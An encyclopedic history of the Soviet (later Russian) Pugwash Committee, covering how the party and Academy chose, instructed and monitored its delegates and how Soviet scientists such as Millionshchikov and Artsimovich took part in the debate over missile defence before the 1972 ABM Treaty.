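# The Soviet Pugwash Committee and its scientists, from Topchiev to Velikhov

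## The committee and its place in the Soviet state

The Soviet Pugwash Committee, a body of the USSR Academy of Sciences, organised Soviet participation in the Pugwash Conferences, the international meetings at which scientists have discussed nuclear weapons and world affairs since 1957. The conferences are named after the village in Nova Scotia, Canada, where the first one met. They shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born British physicist who helped found them. The Soviet committee has continued as the Russian Pugwash Committee since the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

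Pugwash has no written constitution, but it has customs that Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, traces to the beginning. Scientists come by personal invitation, represent only themselves and meet without the press, so that they can talk more freely than delegates at official negotiations. According to the news site Scientific Russia, they tell journalists what they discussed only at the end. The first conference, in July 1957, brought together 22 scientists from ten countries, most of them physicists. They discussed the hazards of nuclear energy, its international control, and the responsibility of scientists.

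A conference without Soviet scientists would have had little point. American and British atomic scientists had formed associations soon after the war and pressed for international control of nuclear energy. When the United Nations failed to agree on it and the arms race began, they concluded that they had to talk to their Soviet colleagues. Such contact hardly existed under Stalin, and planning for a joint conference began only after his death in March 1953.

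Western participants also had a more practical reason to want Soviet colleagues at the meetings. The American physicist Victor Weisskopf thought that Soviet delegates always spoke for their government. He considered this an advantage on the whole, because an argument made to them could quickly reach policymakers in Moscow. The historian Fabian Lüscher reports Weisskopf's view in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), a collection of studies of early Pugwash that draws heavily on archives in Russia and elsewhere.

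### Russell's letter and the London delegation

Soviet involvement began with a letter from the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. On 5 April 1955 he completed a draft statement on the danger of nuclear war, which he sent to seventeen people whose signatures he wanted. The only Soviet among them was Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an experimental physicist and member of the Academy. Skobeltsyn did not see the letter until he returned from Paris on 7 June. He then drafted a reply, which went to the party leadership for approval on 25 June.

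The approved reply was friendly but made no commitments. In it, Skobeltsyn restated Russell's thesis as he understood it, that the new weapons had made war inadmissible as a way of settling disputes, so states would have to settle them peacefully. He wrote that Russell could get all the necessary signatures if he amended the text to reflect this, and suggested that the proposed signatories meet to agree the wording. Geoffrey Roberts, a historian of Soviet foreign policy writing in Kraft and Sachse, considers the reply probably the closest Moscow came to an official position on the statement.

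A Soviet academician could hardly have signed a warning about the survival of mankind without someone senior reading it first, because the subject was politically sensitive. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, had said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. He lost his post early in 1955, and his critics attacked the remark as too gloomy about socialism's chances of surviving a nuclear war. When the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist and president of the Soviet-backed World Peace Council, said much the same in Vienna that January, Moscow sent urgent instructions to make him back down, but he refused.

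The meeting that Skobeltsyn proposed never took place. Russell published the statement in London on 9 July 1955, two weeks after the reply had gone up for approval. It became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, since Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. Only one of its eleven signatories, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from a communist country. Lüscher thinks that the lack of any chance to revise the text may partly explain why no Soviet scientists signed. Russell had initially thought that they would sign only alongside fellow communists.

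Moscow responded faster to the next invitation, which was to a conference on the Manifesto held in London from 3 to 5 August 1955 by the World Association of Parliamentarians for World Government. The other participants were surprised when a Soviet delegation came. Ivan Bardin, a vice-president of the Academy, and Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, had chosen the delegates, and the party leadership approved their list without objection. The chemist Alexander Topchiev led the group, which also included the theoretical physicist Moisey Markov, the biophysicist Alexander Kuzin and the criminologist Sergei Golunsky. Skobeltsyn had to attend a United Nations committee on the same days. Topchiev and Markov would both later head the Soviet Pugwash Committee, which was created two years after the conference.

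### The line of command

The London delegation shows how most of the system worked. The Central Committee of the Communist Party was at the top and approved the delegates. Its own Presidium (called the Politburo before 1952 and after 1966) took the final decisions. Below it, the Academy Presidium, the governing board of the USSR Academy of Sciences, gave each delegation written instructions on what to argue, known as directives, and heard the leader's report when the delegation came home. The Foreign Ministry also had influence, either by proposing people, as Kuznetsov did in 1955, or by suggesting how to use them.

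In the summer of 1957, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Central Committee in a memorandum that a growing international movement of scientists wanted to end nuclear tests, and that the party should take advantage of it. On 2 August the Central Committee ordered a press campaign about Pugwash and a large conference in Moscow against nuclear weapons. By 13 August, a statement calling for an immediate ban had the signatures of 198 Soviet scientists. On 6 September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow's House of Unions.

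Moscow extended the arrangement to its allies. Doubravka Olšáková, writing on Czechoslovakia in Kraft and Sachse, describes Pugwash groups across the Eastern Bloc that copied the hierarchy of their national academies, which answered to the Communist Party. In July 1960 František Šorm, president of the Czechoslovak Academy, received Russell's invitation to a Pugwash conference in Moscow and decided to ignore it. Soviet officials went to the Central Committee of the Czechoslovak party, which overruled him. Moscow then chose which Czechoslovak scientists should come.

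Although the party decided so much, it still sent scientists, partly because the Soviet Academy ran much of the country's research. A Western national academy mostly elects members and gives advice. *Летопись Российской академии наук*, the Academy's official chronicle (Afiani, Bojko and colleagues, 2023), counts 143 research institutes in the Academy by 1957, up from 31 in the mid-1930s. In 1953 and 1954 the Academy drew up a fifteen-year research plan for the whole country on the government's orders. Its leading physicists built the bomb and the first nuclear power station.

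The Academy was too large and too useful to the state to have much independence from it. In May 1957 the government created the Academy's large Siberian branch by decree. Alexander Nesmeyanov, then the Academy's president, recalled in his memoirs that the government had not cleared the decree with the Academy. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, and his colleagues complained that the Academy had become hard to manage and was losing touch with practical life. Two years later the party and government removed its technical institutes.

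A vice-president of the Academy worked more like a minister than a professor. He dealt with institutes, money and staff, and he needed the confidence of both the party and his colleagues. Topchiev, an organic chemist and former deputy minister of higher education, was both vice-president and chief scientific secretary. He could also stand up for the Academy. In September 1959, when Khrushchev wanted to break off parts of it, Nesmeyanov told its Presidium that he and Topchiev had always defended its unity.

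Rotblat gives a generous account of the Soviet delegates. The Academy wanted them to match the Westerners in stature, and used its influence to send its best people, among them the physicists Lev Artsimovich, Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm. Rotblat remembers them as influential with decision-makers at home and unafraid to speak their minds, whether or not they agreed with official policy. But he had spent decades defending Pugwash against the charge of being a Soviet tool, and the directives in the Academy's archive make it hard to believe that every delegate spoke freely on every subject. His account of their standing is more convincing, because the state needed these scientists for other work, which gave them a hearing that an ordinary party official abroad would not have had.

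### When the committee began

The committee's founding date is not entirely clear. The fullest official account is in the Russian Academy of Sciences' *О Российском Пагуошском комитете* (2014), a resolution with a statute for the present-day committee attached. According to the statute, the committee was founded in 1957 under two resolutions of the Academy Presidium, no. 596 of 9 August 1957 and no. 647 of 10 October 1958, and decisions of unnamed "higher bodies".

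Judging by their titles, neither resolution set up a committee. The first concerns the participation of Soviet scientists in the conference at Pugwash, and the second concerns the Academy's delegation to the third conference, held in Austria in September 1958. Papers that Lüscher found in the Academy's archive show that Topchiev reported to the Academy Presidium on the date of each resolution, each time about the conference he had just attended. It seems likely that the committee grew out of the delegation and its reports, and that 1957 is the year the Academy took charge of Pugwash business. The higher bodies may well include the Central Committee, whose decision of 2 August 1957 came a week before the first resolution.

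The 2014 statute is also the best guide to the form that survived. The committee has no legal personality. It exists under the presidium of the Russian Academy, which provides its room and its money, and the Academy pays the annual membership fee to the international organisation. Other provisions bear more directly on who may say what:

- The committee approves the subjects of papers and the individual Russian participants for Pugwash events.
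- It recommends Russians for posts in the international leadership, with the agreement of the Academy's presidium.
- It informs that presidium and interested government departments of the results of meetings.
- Members other than the chair may not speak in the committee's name without permission from the chair or the committee's own presidium.

The last rule is narrower than it may sound, because members can still speak for themselves. The first rule fits less well with the Pugwash custom that people attend as individuals. The Academy's presidium also approves the committee's members, whom the chair proposes, for five-year terms.

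This evidence applies to 2014, not to 1957, when the party leadership approved delegates by name and the Academy had no such detailed rules to cite in its founding resolutions. In both periods, the Academy funded and supervised the committee.

### The heads of the committee

Topchiev led the Soviet group from the first conference until he died in December 1962. Vladimir Kirillin, a physicist and party official, succeeded him and in 1964 handed over to Mikhail Millionshchikov, another physicist. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, Millionshchikov also chaired the Soviet side of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a separate series of private meetings that grew out of Pugwash. He died on 27 May 1973.

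Markov, the physicist from the London delegation of 1955, was the next head and still held the post in the 1980s. Later heads included the physical chemist Vitalii Goldanskii and the aerodynamics specialist Yuri Ryzhov. By November 2013 the economist Alexander Dynkin headed the Russian committee and was director of the Institute for World Economy and International Relations in Moscow, according to a profile on the international Pugwash website (*Alexander Dynkin*, 2013).

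Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who became the best-known Soviet voice on disarmament in the 1980s, appears in the membership list of November 2014 as an ordinary member, with no office. The list doesn't show whether he held office in other years, but the post that made his name in this field was in another Academy body, the Committee of Soviet Scientists, founded in 1983.

The same list gives a fair idea of who belonged to the committee after the Soviet Union collapsed. Vladimir Fortov, the president of the Academy, signed the resolution and was a member. Other members included Yevgeny Primakov, a former prime minister, and Radii Ilkaev and Evgeny Avrorin, veterans of Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories. One of the three deputy chairs, Alexander Nikitin, worked at the Foreign Ministry's university.

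Since then the chair has gone back to the nuclear establishment. The Russian Pugwash Committee's *The "New World Reality" and the History of the Pugwash Movement*, a blog post of 28 January 2025, names Mikhail Kovalchuk as chairman. Kovalchuk is president of the Kurchatov Institute, the nuclear research centre that grew out of the laboratory where Igor Kurchatov directed work on the Soviet bomb. Millionshchikov had once been the institute's deputy director. In December 2024 Kovalchuk devoted part of an edition of his programme on the state television channel Kultura to the history of Pugwash and the Russian committee, with Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, as his guest.

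## How delegates were chosen, instructed and watched under Topchiev

Alexander Topchiev, the chemist who ran the Soviet side of Pugwash until 1962, joined the Communist Party in 1932 and became a professor in Moscow in 1938. The American historian Alexander Vucinich saw Topchiev's job at the Academy in the early 1950s as carrying out Stalinist plans to make Soviet science an ideological and nationalist stronghold. After Stalin's death, Topchiev was one of the first academicians to travel abroad regularly, and he wrote long reports on his trips for the Central Committee and sometimes for Khrushchev. Lüscher, in Kraft and Sachse, describes him as the link between the party's Presidium and the Academy Presidium.

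Topchiev was careful with foreigners. On 25 October 1956 he met Bertrand Russell in the Welsh village of Chirk to discuss the planned conference. Russell wanted distinguished Soviet scientists to come, and assured him that the participants would meet as scientists and leave political demands aside. Russell then asked what he thought about Hungary, where an uprising had begun two days earlier. According to his notes, Topchiev replied that he could hardly give a correct account, since he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

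### Choosing the delegates

Pugwash invites scientists by name, so in principle Russell chose the guests. For the first conference he invited Peter Kapitza and the biologist Nikolai Nuzhdin. Olšáková reports that Moscow let neither go and sent Topchiev, Skobeltsyn and Kuzin instead. The Central Committee's Presidium approved this list, which also included Topchiev's translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko.

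Russell got serious scientists, though not the ones he had asked for. Kapitza did take part in 1960, when the conference was held in Moscow, so the party may have objected less to his presence than to his travelling abroad. Much the same Soviet group went to the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in spring 1958, with the geochemist Alexander Vinogradov as the one new member. This continuity let the Westerners get to know a few people and write to them between meetings. The Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard began writing to Topchiev straight after the first conference and continued for years.

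### What the directives required

The Academy Presidium issued twelve pages of directives for Lac Beauport in its own name. Lüscher, who found them in the Academy's archive, treats them as the party's instructions. Much of their content was foreign policy. The delegates' main task was to mobilise scientists for a ban on atomic and hydrogen weapons and an end to tests. The delegates were to open with a statement on the international situation and then present the proposals in the directives as their own.

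The opening statement was to draw attention to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched the previous October. The delegates were to tell the conference that satellites had opened a new era, in which mankind had to choose between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. The military point was obvious, since a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could in theory also carry a warhead to the United States. According to the historian Vladislav Zubok, however, the Soviet ability to strike America remained hypothetical for many years.

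On radiation, the Academy Presidium went further and told delegates which scientific claims to make. They were to emphasise that fallout from weapons tests could cause cancer, leukaemia and genetic damage. They were also to maintain that neither fissile material for peaceful purposes nor civil nuclear installations endangered health or the environment. But an accident at such an installation could expose people to the same kind of harm as a bomb test, and Soviet research on low doses had only just begun. The Presidium wanted to turn opinion against testing without discrediting nuclear power.

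For the third conference, at Kitzbühel in Austria in September 1958, the delegates had orders to get the participants to condemn American and British military operations in the Middle East, where American troops had landed in Lebanon that July, and to advertise the achievements of Soviet science and technology. Topchiev began by reading out a telegram of greeting from Khrushchev. The audience applauded, but some Western scientists saw the telegram as proof that their Soviet colleagues simply repeated the government's position. Topchiev later told the Academy Presidium that his delegation had persuaded them that it showed how much influence scientists had on the government.

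That influence had limits. In March Khrushchev had announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing, whether or not the other powers did. The United States and Britain kept testing through the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed on 30 September, ten days after the Pugwash press conference in Vienna.

When the fourth conference met at Baden, near Vienna, in the summer of 1959, all three nuclear powers had suspended tests and were negotiating a treaty in Geneva. Their main disagreement was about control, because the Western governments doubted that they could detect every underground or high-altitude explosion. Although scientists might have helped with this technical question, the Academy Presidium instructed its delegates to insist on a complete and permanent end to testing and to "dismantle the unjustified objections" of the Americans and British. Topchiev did not attend. Rotblat later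 described the discussions as very heated, with accusations on both sides.

The directives are much better evidence of what Moscow wanted than of what the delegates did. Few records of the informal conversations survive, as Lüscher points out, and delegates had the most room to depart from their instructions in those conversations.

### The translator and other minders

Pavlichenko also monitored the meetings for the KGB, the Soviet security service. In *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, Rotblat (1998) recalls sharing a car with him and Topchiev on the last stretch of the journey to the first conference, and realising within half an hour that Pavlichenko was more than an interpreter.

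At the first session, Topchiev, who spoke no English, made a statement in Russian, and Pavlichenko added a good deal of party propaganda as he translated it. Eugene Rabinowitch, the American biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and whose native language was Russian, bluntly told Pavlichenko that this was not quite what Topchiev had said and gave the correct translation. Pavlichenko was more careful after that.

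The incident shows that a crude statement from the Soviet side did not always come from the scientist who seemed to be making it. Rotblat told Metta Spencer, in *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, that he also found passages in Soviet papers that did not fit the rest, and openly challenged them as additions. Pavlichenko helped write the movement's history for Soviet readers. He and Vladimir Buzuev published books about Pugwash in 1960, 1964 and 1967.

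Surveillance continued after Topchiev's death. In the same interview with Spencer, Rotblat described a 1973 meeting at which Vasily Emelyanov, a former head of the Soviet atomic energy committee, was convening one of the groups. Another KGB man, whom Rotblat remembered as Sokolov, disliked what he saw and rebuked Emelyanov in front of everyone. Emelyanov could not fight back, despite his seniority. Rotblat said that others, including Kapitza and Tamm, ignored the minders. He knew of no one who had got into trouble directly for it, but some people stopped coming to the meetings, and he presumed this was why. He was recalling events from at least twenty years earlier and could only guess what happened to people once they were back in Moscow.

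Moscow kept a similar hold on its allies. Soviet intervention had sent Czechoslovak scientists to the Moscow conference in 1960, and Olšáková shows that Moscow's control went well beyond that. After the 1964 conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovak scientists proposed a peace research institute for Eastern Europe and planned to host a group of Harvard professors, including Henry Kissinger. The Czechoslovak Communist Party, under pressure from Moscow, refused both. In September 1968, weeks after Warsaw Pact armies had occupied the country, the Soviets ordered the two leading members of the Czechoslovak Pugwash committee to stay in Prague and miss the conference in Nice. The only Czechoslovak who attended was the committee's secretary, Theodor Němec, a long-term agent of the Czechoslovak and Soviet intelligence services. Even he spoke against armed intervention in the affairs of sovereign states.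 A year later, at a conference in Sochi, in the Soviet Union, he asked the participants not to discuss Czechoslovakia as a separate item.

### Reporting home

In August 1957 Topchiev gave the Academy Presidium a full report on the first conference. He mentioned fierce political disagreements, especially between the Soviet and American delegates, but did not go into them. He concluded that scientists from different social systems could find a common language when the vital interests of mankind were at stake. He needed the first point to show that the delegation had made no concessions, and the second to justify sending it again.

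Later reports followed the same pattern. Lüscher describes their style as "speaking Bolshevik", a phrase that Stephen Kotkin, a historian of Stalinism, used for people adopting the party's vocabulary to show their loyalty. Soviet delegates wrote that they had complied with the directives, kept to the party line and defended their government against American criticism. A delegate who had been more flexible in private would have had little reason to report it.

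### The Moscow conference of 1960

In October 1959 Topchiev proposed to the Central Committee that the next year's conference meet in Moscow, adding that this would be politically advantageous. The Central Committee agreed. The organisers first planned the conference for April 1960, then moved it to September and finally to late November, mainly because of the American presidential election, according to Rotblat.

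Meanwhile, on 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. Topchiev wrote to Rabinowitch to protest about the flight and sent copies to the other members of the Continuing Committee, which organised the conferences, urging them to speak out. Rabinowitch replied that he and his colleagues were very unhappy about the setback to relations. Both men wanted to keep Pugwash going, and the conference, the first in the Eastern Bloc, opened on 27 November.

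The Soviet delegation was the largest so far. It included Kapitza, Emelyanov, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and Anatoly Aleksandrov, who had succeeded Kurchatov as director of the Institute of Atomic Energy. According to the official statement, the discussions took place in "a cordial and constructive atmosphere", but the delegation's internal report described arguments with the Americans from the beginning and named the biochemist Paul Doty as one of those who had repeatedly provoked them.

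The internal report is probably more accurate about the quarrels, because both sides had to agree on the public statement. But the delegates who wrote it had a motive to exaggerate. They had to convince the party leadership that they had stood up to the Americans, and a friendly meeting would have been harder to explain.

Petrova (2025), in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*, reads the 1960 Moscow conference as cultural diplomacy, intended to improve the Soviet Union's image abroad. Many of the foreign guests were opinion leaders at home, and the Soviet authorities wanted them to see for themselves that the country had peaceful intentions and then tell others. The Soviet delegates argued for general and complete disarmament and an end to nuclear tests, as the party's guidelines required.

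Petrova also finds that the central Soviet press gave the conference only modest coverage. Most of it was about the arrival of Cyrus Eaton, the American industrialist who had paid for some of the early conferences, and about Pugwash's approval of Soviet successes in space. Lüscher gives the publicity more weight, noting that the conference reached the front page of *Izvestia*. The two accounts could both be right if the papers covered the opening prominently and the rest only briefly. Modest coverage also fits Petrova's view of the event, since the people Moscow most wanted to impress were attending it.

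### What reached the leadership

Topchiev also brought proposals back to Moscow. At Lac Beauport, Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. Topchiev liked the idea, and in June 1958 he and two influential colleagues, Igor Kurchatov and Efim Slavsky, put it to Khrushchev. Kurchatov was the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Slavsky ran the nuclear ministry, which had the cover name Ministry of Medium Machine Building.

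They attached a memorandum on subjects from troop reductions to international trade. They compared the world to an atom that had split in two, warned of the dangers of the Cold War and asked for a relaxation in every area of East-West relations. They argued that more cooperation and more movement of scientists and ideas across borders would reduce the tension. On 17 June the Central Committee's Presidium approved the proposal for a meeting and told them to prepare the documents. The meeting did not take place that year, but an American's suggestion at a conference in Quebec had reached the top of the Soviet leadership in a little over two months.

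Topchiev was more guarded with an idea that contradicted Soviet policy. In September 1959 Szilard sent Khrushchev a letter through Topchiev, enclosing his latest Pugwash paper. Szilard supported a "balance of terror", in which each side keeps the peace because it knows the other could destroy its cities. The official Soviet aim was complete disarmament. On 9 October Topchiev passed the paper to the Central Committee with a hostile summary, accusing Szilard of drawing up a "cynical price list of cities" for mutual annihilation.

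He also advised against publishing it in the Soviet Union. He wrote that the editors would have to print sharp criticism alongside it, which would hardly help relations with a member of the Pugwash movement. His advice protected both the party line and Szilard. It also kept the argument from Soviet readers, although policymakers could see it. Khrushchev did not answer Szilard's letter.

On 31 August 1960 Topchiev told Szilard that the Academy would be happy to host the unofficial talks he wanted, and a small group of Soviet and American participants met in Moscow after the conference. This was the first meeting of what became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group (SADS). The Soviet scientists reported that the discussion had been candid and, as usual, that they had kept to the party line. Emelyanov and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov worried that the American government and press would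 obstruct further contacts. Because of poor health, Szilard handed over his correspondence with Topchiev to Doty, whom the Soviet delegates had singled out as a troublemaker. Doty led the American side of the group from March 1961.

### The mouthpiece charge

American critics of Pugwash argued that Soviet delegates were propagandists and that the Westerners who met them were dupes. The best-known version came from Thomas Dodd, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, whose Internal Security Subcommittee published a staff analysis of the conferences in 1961. Dodd's staff described communist scientists as captives of an inflexible dogma who came to exploit the meetings for Soviet ends. They wrote that scientists from the free world sometimes argued strongly but could not compete with them. The charge was still being made in 1980, when the House intelligence committee received a report that Soviet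 delegates used Pugwash to promote Soviet propaganda.

Dodd's evidence was poor. According to Rubinson, a historian of American scientists and nuclear weapons, it consisted of favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. The Soviet archives have since provided much better evidence for part of the charge, as the directives clearly show that the delegates had orders to promote Soviet policy. The archives do not support the claim that the Westerners were helpless. Rabinowitch corrected the translator in the first session, and the Soviet reports from Moscow contain many complaints about Americans who argued back.

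Weisskopf accepted most of the charge but saw the delegates' closeness to their government as an advantage, and the memorandum of June 1958 suggests that he was right about the access it gave. After the 1960 conference, the American engineer Jerome Wiesner reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with the incoming president, John F. Kennedy, on a test ban. Wiesner then became Kennedy's science adviser, and later wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been very important to his efforts to achieve a ban.

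But the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. At the 1963 Senate hearings on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner in Moscow while planning tests. The scientists may not have known of any plans. A delegate could be honest about what he had heard at home and still mislead his American colleagues, because the government decided how much to tell him.

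Rotblat defended the delegates. He conceded that a few "were obviously sent to push the party line", but said that most were genuine scientists and behaved as such. This is believable, but it doesn't fully answer the charge, since a genuine scientist could also have been given directives. Lüscher gives a better answer, arguing that the delegates were loyal to both the party and their foreign colleagues, though the two loyalties sometimes coexisted uneasily. Many of them seem to have believed in a test ban both as scientists and as socialists, so following the directives did not always mean suppressing their own opinions.

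Topchiev's behaviour over a disarmament congress supports this reading. In 1960 he formally asked the Continuing Committee to send Pugwash delegates to a world congress that the Soviet government was planning in Moscow. Several members were inclined to agree. Rotblat strongly opposed the idea because he saw the congress as a propaganda exercise that would discredit Pugwash in the West, and he eventually won the argument. After the meeting Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. Rotblat thought that Topchiev, though loyal to the party, valued Pugwash as a channel between East and West and did not want it to lose its credibility in the West.

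## Millionshchikov, Artsimovich and the argument over missile defence

Writers who think that Pugwash changed Soviet policy usually point to missile defence, systems that shoot down ballistic missiles in flight. Soviet policy favoured missile defence in the early 1960s, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States that allowed each country very little of it. Between those dates, American scientists argued against missile defence at Pugwash meetings, and according to several accounts two Soviet scientists, Mikhail Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, brought the argument back to the Soviet Union.

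Millionshchikov, head of the Soviet Pugwash Committee from 1964, was the Academy's vice-president for applied physics and mathematics. In his interviews with Spencer, Rotblat called him a very powerful figure who more or less presented the official view, as Topchiev had before him. Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, had been coming to Pugwash longer. Rotblat counted him among those who ignored the KGB's minders and openly contradicted official policy. Millionshchikov is the better test of whether the talks changed anyone's mind, because he began firmly on the other side of the argument.

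### The case against defence

The American argument was mainly about cost. In an invented example, one country has 100 warheads aimed at another, which builds enough interceptors to stop them all. At $20 million for each warhead stopped, this costs $2 billion. The attacker then adds 100 more warheads at $5 million each, for $500 million. Even if every interceptor works, 100 warheads still get through, as many as before the defence was built. The defender has spent four times as much as the attacker, and there are now 200 warheads instead of 100. Decoys would be cheaper still. If the defender's radar could not tell a $100,000 decoy from a warhead, each decoy would use up $20 million worth of interceptors.

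The conclusion depends on the prices. If stopping a warhead cost less than adding one, the attacker would lose the race.

Critics of missile defence also worried that it could encourage a first strike in a crisis. A system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being attacked by surprise. Each side would then have a reason to strike first and to fear that the other was about to do so.

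Rotblat summed up the Soviet answer as "We want to defend our people." For a country that had gone through the German invasion, this was a moral duty, and the American proposal must have sounded strange, since it would have required the government to deliberately leave its cities open to attack and rely on the other side's fear of retaliation. Soviet participants also objected that limiting only defence would have left offensive missiles unrestricted when the United States was well ahead in them.

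### From Udaipur to Venice

In Rotblat's account, the American engineer Jack Ruina argued against the Soviet position on missile defence at a Pugwash conference in India. Millionshchikov listened, defended the Soviet position, and gave no sign of changing his mind. The following year, in Venice, he asked for more detail about how missile defence would affect the arms race. Rotblat concluded that Millionshchikov had put the American argument to the government and the generals, that they had raised objections, and that he wanted answers to take back to them. "In Russia he took our position," Rotblat said. "In our meeting, he took their position!" A little later, according to Rotblat, Millionshchikov accepted the American view completely.

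The Indian conference was at Udaipur in January 1964, not in 1965 as Rotblat thought. The American minutes of a later meeting confirm the year, since a Soviet participant referred to "Udaipur 1964" and Millionshchikov recalled hearing Ruina's proposal in 1964. The Venice conference followed in April 1965, so Rotblat had the order and the interval about right. But he was speaking thirty years afterwards, and in the same interviews he dated Millionshchikov's death, which was in 1973, nine years too late. He also inferred the generals' questions from what Millionshchikov asked in Venice, and did not hear them asked in Moscow.

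He may have given Venice too much credit. In June 1964, between the two conferences, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group (SADS) met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It discussed anti-missile systems, among other subjects, according to *RG XXI-B*, an archive guide by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which sponsored the American side. *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book on how peace movements and scientists affected Soviet policy, relies partly on two Americans who met Millionshchikov before and after these smaller meetings. They found him deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. If they were right, he had begun to change his mind before Venice, and the long private sessions probably influenced him more than the conferences did.

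### The Moscow meeting of December 1967

The fullest surviving evidence of what the two sides told each other comes from a SADS meeting at the House of Scientists in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. By then the Soviets were building a missile defence system around Moscow, and the Americans had announced a "thin" system, which they said was for use against China.

Paul Doty led seven Americans, including Ruina, Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, who was by then a White House consultant. Millionshchikov led ten Soviet participants, including Artsimovich, Kapitza and Alexander Shchukin. The American minutes describe Shchukin as an academician from an electrotechnical institute in Leningrad. He was also a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967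 SADS conference in Moscow*.

Nine more people sat silently at the back, some for only part of the time. They included Colonel General Anatoly Gryzlov of the General Staff; Karetnikov, a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission; and Stepan Korneev, a KGB colonel at the Academy. The National Security Archive identifies another, Sokolov, as the first deputy defence minister, but this is less certain because the minutes give only a surname and Rotblat remembered a KGB minder of the same name. In any case, the armed forces and the weapons industry could now hear the American argument without relying on Millionshchikov to relay it.

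The Americans also had guidance from their government. On 5 December officials from the State Department and other agencies had briefed them in Washington. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all of the group thought the most useful result would be a Soviet agreement to hold the official talks that Washington had already proposed. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, urged them to press for it. According to the notes, the group could properly describe the new American missiles with multiple warheads as a response to uncertainty about Soviet defences.

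Doty and his colleagues made that argument in Moscow. *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' confidential minutes of the meeting, records Doty describing a spiral in which each side assessed the other's plans cautiously and then overreacted. The causes he listed included improvements in anti-missile technology and changes in the relative cost of attack and defence. When Shchukin asked whether missile defence had really triggered multiple warheads, the American analyst George Rathjens said that it had.

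Neither Shchukin nor the aerospace engineer Anatoly Blagonravov accepted this. Blagonravov said that designers would go on improving the range, accuracy and reliability of missiles whatever the other side did about defence, though he conceded that defence could affect the number of missiles. Shchukin repeated at length that improving defence was perfectly moral. He also criticised the American idea of a thin system. He said that a system too thin to affect the balance between the two countries was a "cobweb" that would stop nothing, and that a system meant to defend against third countries would always look ambiguous.

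The Americans had changed their position too. In 1964 they had proposed banning defensive systems alone. Wiesner now circulated a paper accepting that the practical problem was to limit offensive and defensive weapons together, as the Soviet side had always wanted. Millionshchikov said he was very satisfied with this shift. He recalled that in 1964 the Soviet side had not even thought Ruina's proposal worth analysing, because memories of the war were too vivid. They could not put it to the Soviet public, he said, "let alone to ourselves".

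This doesn't fit well with Rotblat's claim of a complete conversion. Millionshchikov was still defending the old refusal and saying that the Americans had changed their position. He may have been speaking partly for the people at the back, as Rotblat thought he did at Pugwash. But the agenda he presented included "reducing ABM [anti-ballistic missile] systems and keeping them thin", which a firm believer in defending the whole country would hardly have proposed. Most likely, he had come to accept limits on defence, provided that they came with limits on offensive missiles, and the Americans agreed to those terms.

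Millionshchikov said it was too early to take these questions to the government. If he recommended them to a Soviet leader, he would be examined "as if he were a student", and he did not want to face questions he couldn't answer. This remark also supports Rotblat, who thought something similar had happened before Venice.

Artsimovich said much less about missile defence. When Doty suggested that the side which first built it should have considered its effect on disarmament, Artsimovich replied that the Soviets did not distinguish between thin and thick systems, and that perhaps those who had introduced the distinction should have given it some thought. He also complained that Soviet scientists could not buy American computers. Wiesner sympathised but pointed out that a missile defence system needed advanced computers too. The minutes do not show Artsimovich opposing his own country's system,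 so the case for his influence must depend on what he did elsewhere.

The Vietnam War took up all of the second day and part of the third, and Kissinger spoke mostly about it. Millionshchikov said he could not imagine any arms agreement while the war went on. Doty reminded him that the two governments were negotiating a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons despite the war. The meeting ended with a list of questions for further study, the first being whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on missile defence. Millionshchikov would not set a date for the next meeting.

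### The treaty of 1972

The official talks took almost two more years to start. President Lyndon Johnson pressed for them, but the Soviet leaders linked them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, according to a US State Department summary. In August 1968, just before the two governments were due to announce the talks, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia. SADS met again in Moscow on 30 October 1969, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki that November.

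The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty followed in May 1972. It allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, and an amendment in 1974 cut this to one. Neither was allowed to defend its whole territory. The two governments signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles at the same time, so they dealt with offence and defence together, much as Wiesner and Millionshchikov had discussed. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

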